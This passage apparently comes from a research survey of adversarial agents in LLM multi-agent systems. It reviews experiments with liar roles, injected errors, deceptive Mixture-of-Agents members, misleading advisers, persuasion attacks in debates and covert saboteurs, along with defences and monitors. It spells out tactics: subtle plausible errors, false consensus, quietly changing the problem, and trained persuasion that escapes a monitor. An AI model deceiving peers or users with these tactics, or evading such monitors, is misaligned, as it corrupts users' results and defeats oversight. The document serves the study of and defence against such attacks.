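### Rewritten roles and altered messages

AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's profile, is closer to a liar role than AutoInject, which alters an honest agent's messages. The rewritten profile contains instructions to make errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice, but the number of errors depends on the agent. With AutoInject, the experimenter sets the number.

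With GPT-3.5, permanently corrupting an agent's role lowered scores by 11.42 points, slightly less than the 12.12 points for AutoInject, which alters only a few lines. One reason is that agents with rewritten profiles tended to go back to helping. They also sometimes made no error at all, because the profile asked for errors that were hard to spot. AutoInject avoids both problems because it corrupts the message after the agent has written it.

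With GPT-4o, the rewritten roles became much more harmful, causing a drop of 18.22 points, compared with 11.28 for AutoInject. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better instruction-following. The design also contributes, because GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors in every run, even when the agents ran on GPT-4o and were better at catching them. A rewritten agent ran on GPT-4o too, so it became as capable as the other agents. Replacing a role prompt in a real system would have the same effect, since the lying agent would run on whatever model the system uses.

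Errors that let a program run but make it do the wrong thing, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, caused larger drops than errors that break Python's syntax. When the share of faulty lines in each message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems improved, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

Some systems did better with injected errors than without them. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD on the judging task. In one Camel conversation, an agent spotted an injected bug and asked for a rewrite, which also removed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. Rewritten roles produced a gain in only one setting. An experiment that corrupts messages at random can therefore underestimate the harm of an agent that is trying to mislead.

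### Correcting the liar or replacing it

Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. The Challenger adds a sentence or two to every agent's profile allowing the agent to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. On the programming task, a rewritten coder lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

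The same pair of repairs did badly when Lee and colleagues compared it with MA-Mesh and RTADev, a system that checks each new piece of work against earlier ones. An adversary wrote misleading content into role prompts, and the systems had to build complete desktop and web applications. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini.

| System | Desktop apps, clean → attacked | Web apps, clean → attacked | Attacked agents found |
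|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1 → 6.8 | 45.3 → 15.1 | 24%; 25% |
| RTADev | 66.3 → 28.6 | 40.2 → 11.2 | 66%; 59% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 → 64.0 | 59.7 → 48.0 | 93%; 91% |

MA-Mesh puts a proxy between each agent and the rest to check the agent's output. If the output falls short of the agent's role, the proxy returns feedback and asks for another attempt. After too many failures, a separate agent that takes no part in the task creates a replacement with a refined role description. The replacement does not have the malicious prompt, whereas an Inspector has to catch every later message from the liar.

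In an ablation on the web tasks that combined crashed agents, scrambled prompts and corrupted outputs, MA-Mesh scored 49.8%, compared with 17.6% without the peer checks and 4.1% without replacement. This suggests that replacement matters a great deal, but the 4.1% figure probably exaggerates how much it helps against a liar, because crashed agents can only be replaced.

Lee and colleagues report the share of attacked agents that MA-Mesh found but not the share of its alarms that were correct. A false alarm leads to an extra attempt or a new copy of an honest agent, which is a much smaller loss than excluding that agent's work. MA-Mesh can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a system that permanently removes suspected agents. Its proxies and the agent that makes replacements stayed intact in every run, so the experiments don't cover an attacker who compromises them.

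Lee and colleagues also tried scrambling words in the prompts instead of writing misleading prompts. The Challenger and Inspector then scored 12.5% on web apps, slightly less than with the adversary. On desktop apps they scored 19.3%, compared with 6.8% with the adversary. As with the nonsensical roles in *The Society of HiveMind*, some of the damage comes from an agent losing the instructions it needs to do its job, rather than from malice.

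### Deceivers in a Mixture-of-Agents

A Mixture-of-Agents arranges language models in layers. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final aggregator reads the second set and gives the system's answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when some of the first six are deceptive.

Their main test makes the aggregator depend on the other agents. It uses 500 hard questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with four options per question and passages of about 5,000 tokens. The six agents read the passage, but the aggregator sees only their arguments. The truthful agents are also given the correct option and write arguments that support it without naming it. Without the passage or any help, Llama-3.1-70B answers 46.2% of the questions correctly. As the aggregator of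 six truthful agents, it answers 97.4% correctly.

Wolf and colleagues used two kinds of deceivers. A promoter had the same system prompt as a truthful agent, but they gave it a wrong option as the right one. It argued for a falsehood without being instructed to deceive, much like the model that gives outdated information "in good faith". An opposer was closer to a liar role. It argued for the wrong option and against the right one, and its prompt allowed it to make things up.

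| Deceivers | First layer / second layer | Accuracy with promoters | Accuracy with opposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 0 / 3 | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 3 / 0 | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| 6 | 3 / 3 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

The position of the deceivers had a surprisingly large effect. With three promoters in the second layer, accuracy was still 87.2%, even though everything the aggregator read came from an agent with the wrong answer. The promoters had read three truthful arguments and evidently passed on enough of them for the aggregator to find the right option. With three opposers in the first layer, accuracy was only 23.2%, half the aggregator's accuracy alone, even though the three honest agents after them had both the passage and the right answer.

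When Wolf and colleagues then made the deceivers ignore what they had read, those close to the aggregator did more harm than those further away. A late position is therefore dangerous only if the liar ignores the honest agents' work.

Larger aggregators were more accurate on this task when there was one opposer. Accuracy was 71.8% for an aggregator of 8 billion parameters, 87.8% for 70 billion and 91.8% for 405 billion. With six opposers, all three models scored below 10%.

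A single opposer did the most damage when each agent had only part of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy was 92.8% when all agents were truthful. It fell to 44.3% when the second layer included one opposer that ignored the others' arguments. In a separate comparison, Wolf and colleagues removed the deceiver along with its part of the passage, and accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points even though the system had less information.

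QuALITY is an extreme case because the aggregator can't check anything for itself. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general questions, it can use its own knowledge. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge prefers the system's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 38.1%, and the truthful seven-agent system scored 49.2%. When the Llama-3.1-405B agent in the second layer was deceptive, the system's score fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain over Llama-3.1-70B alone. On this benchmark, larger aggregators lost about as much to the deceiver as smaller ones.

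Wolf and colleagues also tested four defences that need no training, partly inspired by the lotteries and votes that Venice used to elect its doge. On QuALITY, against the opposer that had cut accuracy to 44%, they scored as follows:

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout & Vote | Runs the aggregator on different subsets of the second layer's arguments and takes a majority vote | 61% |
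| Dropout & Cluster | Runs the same subsets, groups the resulting answers by similarity and keeps the larger group | 80% |
| Cluster & Filter | Groups the arguments themselves and discards the smaller group | 82% |
| Cluster & Prompt | Tells the aggregator the groups but discards nothing | 55% |

The number of subsets that contain the liar's argument helps explain the weak result for Dropout & Vote. Three arguments have seven non-empty subsets, and four of these include the liar's argument. If the liar persuades the aggregator whenever its argument is present, it wins the vote four to three.

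Cluster & Filter depends on the liar's argument being the one that differs from the others. Splitting three arguments into two groups always leaves one on its own, so the method discards one argument on every question, even if all three agents are honest. This did no visible harm on AlpacaEval, where the defended system scored 50.2%, about the same as the truthful one. But two liars in the second layer who argued alike could form the larger group, and the system would then discard the honest argument. Wolf and colleagues tested their defences against only one deceiver.

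### A leader with a misleading adviser

An agent that makes the final decision can sometimes redo the work itself. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) paired a leader with an adviser whose task was to mislead it. In most of their experiments, the problem is to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. The correct friction factor for this slow flow is $64/Re$, where $Re$ is the Reynolds number, and gives a loss of 0.32 pascals. The adviser insists on $25/Re$, which gives 0.125 pascals.

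The leader ran on GPT-4o mini. It accepted the adviser's answer in every trial when its system prompt had no warning about misleading advice, and in 43.3% of trials when the prompt included one.

Wiesmeier and colleagues found that when all the advisers were supportive, leaders that had been warned kept looking for a liar that wasn't there and more often ran out of turns without deciding. Leaders that were free to write at length rejected the false answer in up to 87% of trials. Wiesmeier and colleagues think these leaders were more likely to solve the problem themselves before considering the advice.

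Speaking order also mattered. When a supportive adviser spoke before the misleading one, the leader never accepted the false answer in 30 trials. In the reverse order, the leader accepted it 30% of the time. The paper gives this figure as 46.7% elsewhere, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The order effect fits the result for first-layer deceivers in the Mixture-of-Agents, although early agents there also had more later agents to influence.

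As in the programming experiments, leaders found errors that looked almost right the hardest to reject. In a beam problem, fewer than 10% of leaders accepted a formula for the wrong cross-section shape, but significantly more accepted a formula for the right shape turned on its side. In a division problem, half of the leaders accepted a wrong result that looked like a rounded version of the right one.

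Leaders running on GPT-4o or o3-mini never accepted the false answer to the pipe problem, but with about 30 trials for each model, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 12%. GPT-4o leaders were correct only 62% of the time because they made other mistakes, so an attack success rate of zero does not mean the answers were accurate.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

A lying agent in a system with tools can spoil an answer, and it may also persuade an honest agent to send a message, delete a file or buy something. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) introduces the BAD-ACTS benchmark to measure this risk. The benchmark has 188 harmful actions across four systems, one each for planning travel, writing financial articles, writing code and holding debates. One agent, the adversary, is told to keep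 up its normal role while getting another agent to perform a particular harmful action. Each agent takes a turn as the adversary, and the tools are simulated.

Attack success rate is the share of runs in which the targeted agent performs the action, identified by keywords in its messages and tool calls. It ranged from 24.6% for Qwen3-32B to 44.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. The rate was higher for GPT-4.1 (41.5%) than for GPT-4o mini (32.8%), and higher for Llama-3.1-70B than for its 8-billion-parameter version (34.3%). Nöther and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. But the adversary always ran on the same model as its targets, so larger models may instead be better at manipulating. Testing large adversaries against small targets, and small adversaries against large targets, would help distinguish the two explanations.

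A general warning in every agent's system prompt had little effect on the attack success rate, which fell by 3.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and rose by 3.3% for GPT-4.1 (both relative). A guardian agent that reads messages and stops the run when it detects adversarial behaviour cut the rate by 55% and 24% respectively (also relative), with false alarms about 5% of the time. Stopping the run prevents the harmful action but leaves the user's task unfinished, so a lying agent can still obstruct the group.

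TAMAS, a benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, covers 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. It divides outcomes into four levels: immediate refusal, delayed refusal, a failed attempt, and a successful attack. With GPT-4o in a system run by a central orchestrator, one compromised agent succeeded in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the system tried to carry out the malicious action and failed, so it never refused. Pairs of colluding agents succeeded in only 2% of cases, but the other 98% were also failed attempts. The low success rate for collusion is therefore weak evidence that the agents resisted it.

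Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in an Effective Robustness Score. Its published values match the harmonic mean of a safety score $S$ and the share $P$ of harmless tasks that the system completes:

$$\text{ERS}=\frac{2SP}{S+P}$$

In a system where agents take turns in a fixed order, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the highest safety score of the ten models, at 54.5, but it completed only 17% of the harmless tasks, so its combined score was 25.9. GPT-4o had a safety score of 25.3 but completed 49% of the harmless tasks, so its combined score was higher, at 33.4.

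### Robust systems and weak ones

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, give the clearest warning about low attack success rates. Their benchmark has 1,356 test cases in which an attacker reaches one agent through its inputs, profile or messages. The attacker aims to make the system do something other than its task, perform the task worse, or reveal confidential information. They measure how often the attack succeeds and how useful each system is with and without it.

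CAMEL, tested here in a larger version than the two-agent one Huang and colleagues used, looked the safest of the six systems. When it ran on GPT-4o mini, attackers never managed to redirect it on medical questions, but it answered only 7.3% of those questions correctly with no attacker present. A debate system answered 70.0% correctly, and attackers redirected it in 25% of cases. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL may fail to carry out injected instructions for the same reason it fails at its ordinary tasks.

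A system can have a low attack success rate simply because it can't do what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agents go along with the injected instruction and can carry it out. A system that always goes along but can do only 15% of the tasks has an attack success rate of 15%. A system that goes along a quarter of the time and can do 80% has a rate of 20%. The first looks safer, although it never resists the injected instruction. A simple control would be to have the user openly request a harmless version of the injected task. If the system can't do that either, its low attack success rate isn't evidence of resistance. The same problem affects the starred results in BAD-ACTS, where stars mark models that couldn't follow their role or use the tools. Qwen3-32B has two starred results, which help give it the lowest overall rate even though attackers succeeded 64.6% of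 the time in travel planning, the highest rate for any model in that setting.

Measuring the drop in accuracy has a similar weakness, because accuracy that starts near zero can't fall much further. The next table gives ACIARENA's programming scores when the attacker tried to make the system fail.

| System | Clean score | Attacked score | Drop (points) | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
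| CAMEL | 14.4% | 8.2% | 6.2 | 43% |
| AgentVerse | 57.8% | 35.1% | 22.7 | 39% |
| AutoGen | 51.1% | 4.5% | 46.7 | 91% |

CAMEL lost by far the fewest points, but it lost a slightly larger share of its clean score than AgentVerse did. Because the choice of measure changes which system looks better, papers have good reason to publish the clean score alongside the drop.

The same problem makes it hard to tell which features protect a system. An and colleagues credit CAMEL's critic, which checks the work but communicates in only one direction, with containing malicious messages. They also attribute CAMEL's low attack success to poor performance, and we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. They have stronger evidence that a system shouldn't be judged by its topology alone, because changing only the agents' roles made an almost always successful attack largely ineffective.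 Huang and colleagues' ranking of structures might therefore change with different roles.

ACIARENA also suggests why a lying answer is harder to stop than a foreign instruction. An and colleagues' defence, ACI-Sentinel, cuts each message down to what the task requires. On programming tasks in AutoGen, it reduced the success rate of information theft from 54.0% to 0.2%, but that of sabotage only from 96.4% to 82.9%. A request for someone's password is easy to cut because a programming task doesn't need it, whereas wrong code looks like what the next agent needs. The defence did stop most sabotage in MetaGPT (79.6% to 7.1%), but in AgentVerse the success rate of sabotage rose from 60.4% to 73.8%.

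An and colleagues say that Cursor, a code editor, and Salesforce's Agentforce already divide work among agents. The studies in this section are all laboratory tests, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't measure how often anyone tampers with role prompts in such products.

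## Debate experiments with an agent that argues for a wrong answer

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question, so honest agents can outnumber a liar again. But they also read the liar's reasons before they give their final answers, which doesn't happen in a simple vote. Most of the experiments in this section follow the same steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
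2. Each agent reads the others' answers and explanations, then keeps its answer or changes it.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote on the last answers decides.

### How persuasion adds to a bad vote

Without discussion, a liar controls only its own vote. In the earlier yes/no example, honest agents are right 80% of the time and the liar is always wrong. With two honest agents and one liar, the majority is right only when both honest agents are, which happens on 64% of questions. The majority of three honest agents would be right on 89.6%.

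Now let the agents read each other's reasons once and revise. If an honest agent with the right answer gives in to the liar with probability $p$, and one with the wrong answer accepts a correct colleague's argument with probability $c$, the majority is right with probability

$$0.64(1-p)^2+0.32(1-p)c.$$

The first term covers questions on which both honest agents start out right and neither gives in. The second covers those on which only one starts out right, holds firm and corrects the other. With $p=0.2$ and $c=0.3$, accuracy falls to 48.6%, about 15 points below the 64% from voting without discussion. The honest agents would have to correct each other 90% of the time to get back to 64%. Debate can still help a group with no liar, which is why designers use it, but the discussion that lets honest agents correct each other also lets a liar mislead them.

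### The early attacks on debates

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment with three agents and three rounds. They gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to keep its answer. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), medical entrance exams and a legal benchmark. Each test used 100 questions and five runs.

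In one debate, GPT-3.5 agents had to explain why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflows. Both honest agents began with the right answer, that some standard functions don't check the length of text. The adversary blamed a missing check on external memory. After reading this, one honest agent decided that the wrong option was the broader explanation and switched, which gave the wrong answer two of the three votes.

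Amayuelas and colleagues measured how the majority's accuracy and the other agents' agreement with the adversary changed between the first and last rounds. The adversary's wrong vote already counts in the first round, when nobody has read its argument. The change therefore reflects what the agents do to each other's answers, and it leaves out the damage from the vote itself. (It isn't an accuracy drop in the sense used so far.)

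| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU agreement | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | +27.5 | −25.6 | +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | +39.1 | −12.2 | +32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | +20.0 | −9.2 | +17.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | +9.8 | −16.6 | +19.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −10.0 | +2.6 | −10.4 |

The changes are in points. In the first four rows, accuracy fell as agreement with the adversary rose, as expected if the adversary was persuading the other agents. GPT-4o agents agreed with the adversary less as the debate went on. Their accuracy on MMLU still fell by 6 points, but a drop of that size on 100 questions is weak evidence of harm.

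Longer debates didn't help. Amayuelas and colleagues tried up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA and found that agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate because the adversary's vote counted for less, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the honest agents that an adversary might be present helped with most models.

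Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues reached much the same conclusions in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). A single persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect against this. The abstract doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later tested versions of both attacks on agents built on the newer model Qwen3.5-9B. The attack from Amayuelas and colleagues lowered the honest agents' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points from 68.9%, and the one from Kraidia and colleagues lowered it by 12.5 points. Both drops are near the bottom of the 10–40% range on either reading.

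### Bad arguments and missing colleagues

An adversary harms a debate both by misleading the other members and by taking the place of one that might have helped them. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* to separate these two effects.

The experiments compared groups of three agents that differed in one member. For example, two agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, and the third was another Llama agent, an honest agent on gpt-oss-120b, or an adversary on gpt-oss-120b. The adversary received a plausible wrong answer, computed in advance, and had to commit to it and give brief reasons. It had the same length limit per round as the others, so it couldn't gain influence by writing more. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer four times.

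The table gives the final accuracy of the honest agents from the original model family, so it excludes the third member's answers when that member is an outsider. The first two rows use 262 hard mathematics problems. The last uses easier school arithmetic, with Gemma 2B as the outsider.

| Original agents | Third member from same family | Honest outsider | Adversarial outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
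| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The Llama-70B agents scored 49.3 points lower with an adversary than with the honest outsider. Of that difference, 29.3 points were the loss of the outsider's help, and 20.0 were a fall below the score of three Llama agents. Some of those 20 points could come from losing the third Llama agent, but most are probably due to the adversary's arguments. The third agent seems to have contributed very little, since the all-Llama group started at 44.3% and ended slightly lower.

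GPT-4.1 lost 6.9 points, nearly all of them (6.6) from missing help. The small Llama model lost 10.5 points, mostly from the adversary's active harm (6.9).

Nilayam and colleagues divide the loss differently because they measure the harmful-revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. They call the difference in this rate between groups with an adversarial outsider and groups with an honest one the replacement cost. For Llama-70B, the rate was 89.1% in the all-Llama group, 35.2% with an honest outsider and 90.0% with an adversary, so the replacement cost is 54.8 points. The adversary's rate is 0.9 points above the all-Llama group's, and the other 53.9 points come from losing the honest outsider's help.

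The adversary did a lot of harm that this rate doesn't show, because the rate was already close to its ceiling. The rate also counts a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful. Agents in the all-Llama group changed only 12.3% of their answers at the first revision, while agents facing the adversary changed 44.2%. Combining the published revision rates with the accuracy after each round suggests that about 4% of answers went from right to wrong in the all-Llama group and about 14% with the adversary.

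The choice of measure also affects the advice to someone deciding whether to add an outsider that might be compromised. Let $B$ be the benefit from an honest outsider and $H$ the harm from an adversarial one, both relative to a group from one model family. Adding the outsider is worthwhile on average if its probability of being adversarial is below

$$q^*=\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Nilayam and colleagues calculate 98.4% for Llama-70B, 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 76.5% for the small model. Using final accuracy instead gives 59%, 96% and 34%, respectively. The second set is more useful for judging the answer at the end of the debate.

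Nilayam and colleagues also kept a Llama adversary in the group and replaced one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent. Among questions that all the honest agents initially answered correctly, at least one of them abandoned the right answer 30.8% of the time before the replacement and 6.1% after it. They conclude that diversity makes the remaining agents more robust. But gpt-oss-120b is probably much better at these problems than Llama, so the improvement may come partly from counting a stronger agent. Reporting the remaining Llama agent's results separately would show how much protection it received.

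#### When accuracy stays the same

The honest agents in a GPT-4.1 group with a GPT-4.1 adversary ended with 1,173 right answers, the same number as an all-honest group. As with the MMLU scores earlier, the net change hides differences in individual answers. Of these, 78 were right in the all-honest group but wrong in the attacked one, and another 78 were wrong in the all-honest group but right in the attacked one. On some questions the adversary kept the group on a wrong answer, while on others its presence stopped honest agents from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

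The quality of the adversary's argument didn't seem to matter in this group. Nilayam and colleagues tried a bare wrong answer, a confident assertion, a brief rationale and an elaborate false derivation, each on 100 problems, and found no trend. But the adversary hardly affected this group to begin with, so the test had little chance of finding one.

Persistence can give an honest agent undue influence too. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes a debate between three models with no planted adversary. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, but Qwen-VL changed its own verdict 324 times citing Grok's reasoning. A detector based only on stubbornness, influence and frequent errors would probably flag Grok.

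### An insider trained to persuade

Ju and colleagues give stronger evidence that persuasive skill matters. They trained an adversary, which they call an insider, to persuade the members of a particular group. Three honest agents debated with it for three rounds on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then submitted their final answers. The insider's answer didn't count in the vote, so it could do harm only by changing the honest agents' answers.

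The comparison below uses the same 400 questions and three runs for each adversary. P-RL is an earlier model that other researchers trained to persuade. The "unnoticed success" column gives the share of debates in which most honest agents chose the adversary's answer and a monitor failed to identify the adversary.

| Adversary | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor identified it | Unnoticed success |
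|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| P-RL | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

An untrained version of the insider with the same goal left the honest agents at 61.0%, a loss of about 8 points. Training and planning increased the loss to more than 43 points.

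In one debate, the agents were asked to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. The insider insisted that the sum was 12, and an honest agent that had correctly answered 10 adopted the insider's calculation. An insider in these debates can persuade an honest agent without a subtle argument, even when the error is easy to check.

#### Suggestible and neutral agents

System prompts gave the honest agents different personalities. Two were neutral and weighed the other agents' arguments against their own reasoning. The third was extremely suggestible and preferred other agents' answers to its own. This group is easier to mislead than three neutral agents would be, so it matters which agents the insider persuaded.

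The averages show that the insider persuaded neutral agents too. The three honest agents' accuracies add up to 206.7 points without an attack and 76.2 with the insider. Even if the suggestible agent went from always right to always wrong, the two neutral agents' average must have fallen from about 53% to 38%. If all three were equally accurate without the attack, the neutral agents lost an average of at least about 31 points.

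The same calculation gives a different result for the weaker adversaries. If the suggestible agent's accuracy fell by 33 points and the neutral agents were unaffected, that would account for all the damage from the attack by Amayuelas and colleagues. These adversaries may therefore appear strong partly because the group includes a suggestible agent. Running the same debates with three neutral agents would show whether this is so.

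Ju and colleagues also used a stubborn personality in a game where agents on a number line had to meet at one position. The honest agents met in 45.8% of games without the insider and in 14.0% with it. The insider had no effect when its only connection was to a stubborn agent at the centre of a star network. It also had no effect at the end of a chain, so the protection may come from the insider having only one connection rather than from the stubborn personality.

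#### What the monitor missed

The monitor read the question and the full debate after the debate had ended, but was not given the correct answer. It identified the insider in 13.0% of the debates that included one, but it also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no adversary. If one debate in ten contained the insider, fewer than 7% of the monitor's accusations would be correct.

The monitor probably has this weakness partly because it ran on Qwen3.5-9B, the same model as the honest agents, so an argument that convinces them is likely to convince it too. A monitor that uses a different model, or works out the answer before reading the debate, might do better.

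Three defences that filter messages or answers raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4% to between 32.3% and 46.1%. Ju and colleagues raised it to 68.8% by training the honest agents to prefer replies that kept the answer they would have given without the insider. Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly, to 71.3%, which is some evidence that the training didn't make the agents reject good corrections. The agents also resisted P-RL, which had not been part of their training. Ju and colleagues didn't test an insider retrained against the new agents, so the protection may not last as long as these results suggest.

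### Saboteurs that seem to cooperate

All the adversaries so far argue openly for a particular wrong answer, but an agent can also harm a group while appearing to do its job. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested four such roles. One agent defends a reasonable but inferior option. Another presents false information as accepted fact or expert consensus. A third gradually moves the discussion to a different problem, and a fourth delays the group with unnecessary detail.

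Xie and colleagues tested groups of GPT-4o mini agents, each with one saboteur in a random position, on 100 questions from each of six sources: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, two sets of mathematics problems, programming tasks and biographies of computer scientists. They arranged the groups in three ways. In the decentralised arrangement, equal agents discussed the problem and voted. In the centralised one, a coordinator handed out subtasks and a validator checked the result. In the layered one, an analyst passed parts of the task to specialists, and a validator combined their work.

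The table averages their accuracy drops over the six sources, in points.

| Saboteur's role | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends a poor option | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 16 |
| Claims false facts or consensus | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 29 |
| Changes the problem | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 33 |
| Delays the group | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 7 |

False facts did the most harm on average, particularly when the agents talked freely. Changing the problem caused the largest single drop, cutting accuracy on decentralised programming tasks from 84% to 51%. Even well-written code fails its tests if it solves the wrong problem. Defending a poor option did more damage on multiple-choice questions, where the alternatives to argue for are already listed.

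In tests by Xie and colleagues, layered systems' accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94% to 69% when the saboteur changed the task, and on average these systems lost more accuracy than centralised ones. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe layered systems as highly robust, with accuracy on school mathematics staying high under every attack. Each test had 100 questions, so individual scores are uncertain by roughly 4 or 5 points, and small differences between the arrangements shouldn't carry much weight.

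On programming tasks with a saboteur that changed the problem, accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. It also fell as the number of discussion rounds rose from one to four. Amayuelas and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger groups were more accurate overall. The results may differ because a majority vote limits the effect of one wrong answer, while extra agents that build on a changed problem add support for it. Every run of the programming experiment included a saboteur, so measuring how much of the decline it caused would require runs with honest groups of each size.

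#### Why each message can look competent

A message that defends a cautious solution may contain no false statements. A judge would notice the problem only by knowing a better solution or seeing the agent repeatedly argue against the best option. Similarly, asking for one more check is often good practice, and the delay becomes obvious only when somebody counts the requests.

If the saboteur changes the problem, its message can be correct for the new problem. To notice the change, a judge has to compare the message with the user's original request, and after several rounds the other agents' messages may also be about the new problem. A false fact is an error within a single message, but if the agent states it confidently and the judge can't look it up, the message reads like any other expert advice.

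This fits the engineering experiments with a lying adviser, where Wiesmeier and colleagues found that the subtlety of an error affected whether the leader rejected it. Rating each message for fluency, relevance or professionalism can therefore miss the saboteur.

### Looking for changes in behaviour

Xie and colleagues built a detector, AgentXposed, that looks at how an agent's behaviour changes during the task. It uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions, including honesty-humility and conscientiousness. A language-model judge gives each agent a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension, based on its role description and early messages. It updates these scores as the agent writes more. For agent $i$ and dimension $k$, the change after turn $t$ is

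$$\Delta_{i,t}^{(k)}=\left|s_{i,t}^{(k)}-s_{i,0}^{(k)}\right|,$$

where $s_{i,0}^{(k)}$ is the initial score and $s_{i,t}^{(k)}$ the current one. If the average change is greater than 1, the detector asks the agents follow-up questions based on their earlier answers and updates the scores again. It then identifies the culprit by the size of the change. The questioning borrows from the Reid technique, a method that police use to interrogate suspects.

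The scores only summarise how a judge reads the agents' messages, so they don't require the agents to have personalities in the human sense. The first score relies partly on the agent's declared role, which an attacker can leave intact, and on early messages, which a saboteur may already have written. An agent that behaves badly but consistently from the start might therefore show little change.

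Xie and colleagues tested detection only on the MMLU debates and report precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1. For the decentralised groups, with 80 saboteurs for each role, the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Saboteur's role | MMLU accuracy drop | Saboteurs caught | False accusations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends a poor option | 12 points | 59 of 80 | 13 | 77.6 |
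| Claims false facts or consensus | 9 points | 54 of 80 | 15 | 72.5 |
| Changes the problem | 6 points | 53 of 80 | 15 | 71.6 |
| Delays the group | 2 points | 45 of 80 | 14 | 64.8 |

F1 was above 71 for every role in these groups according to the paper's text, but 64.75 for delay according to its table. In centralised groups, F1 was above 89 against two blunter adversaries, one that confidently stated invented facts and one with an openly manipulative personality. Agents that seem to cooperate are evidently harder to detect, though AgentXposed caught more than half of them.

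These figures come from debates that included a saboteur, so precision would be lower if most groups were honest. Scores based on HEXACO did better than those based on two other personality models, but for delay in decentralised groups they caught only four more of the 80 saboteurs than scores based on one of those models, MBTI.

#### After detection

Xie and colleagues also tried removing the agent that defended a poor option. This raised accuracy by about 10 points in several settings on knowledge and arithmetic tasks, but lowered it in all three arrangements on programming tasks. Sending the suspected agent a message that appeared to come from the user and repeated its intended role and task instead raised accuracy by 2–4 points.

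Removing a lying agent stops its bad advice but doesn't supply the help an honest agent would have given. Nilayam and colleagues measured that help directly, and for GPT-4.1 its absence accounted for almost all of the loss. Replacing a suspected liar with an honest agent could therefore help much more than excluding it.

### Comparing liars, advocates and saboteurs

Xie and colleagues see a trade-off between damage and concealment, because the roles that lowered accuracy more in their MMLU tests were also easier to detect. They didn't test detection on programming or biographies, where changing the problem and inventing facts did far more damage than on MMLU, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

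The insider is a counterexample. Ju and colleagues tested it on the same questions and against the same honest agents as P-RL, and found that it did more damage and that the monitor detected it much less often. Persuasive skill seems to help an adversary both mislead the group and avoid detection, at least when the monitor judges arguments by how convincing they are.

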